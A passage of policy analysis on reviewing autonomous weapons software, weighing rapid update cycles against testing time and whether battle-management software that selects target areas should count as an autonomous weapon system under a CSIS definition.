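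The directive also requires developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, but it encourages frequent updates. If new versions arrive every two weeks and full trials take a month, soldiers will always be using software that testers have not finished checking. An army could fix urgent faults immediately and save other changes to the recogniser for two or three releases a year.

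An update to another system could change the attack without changing the munition. Suppose the army installs new battle-management software that chooses the search areas and sends munitions to them. A commander who used to draw each area on the map now approves a list of 40. CSIS argues that software which selects targets and directs weapons should count as an autonomous weapon system. A reviewer who treats only the munition as the weapon would find nothing new to examine under its existing approval, because its recogniser, timer and link are unchanged. A reviewer who accepts CSIS's definition would start again, and ask how often the new software sends a munition to an area with civilians in it.
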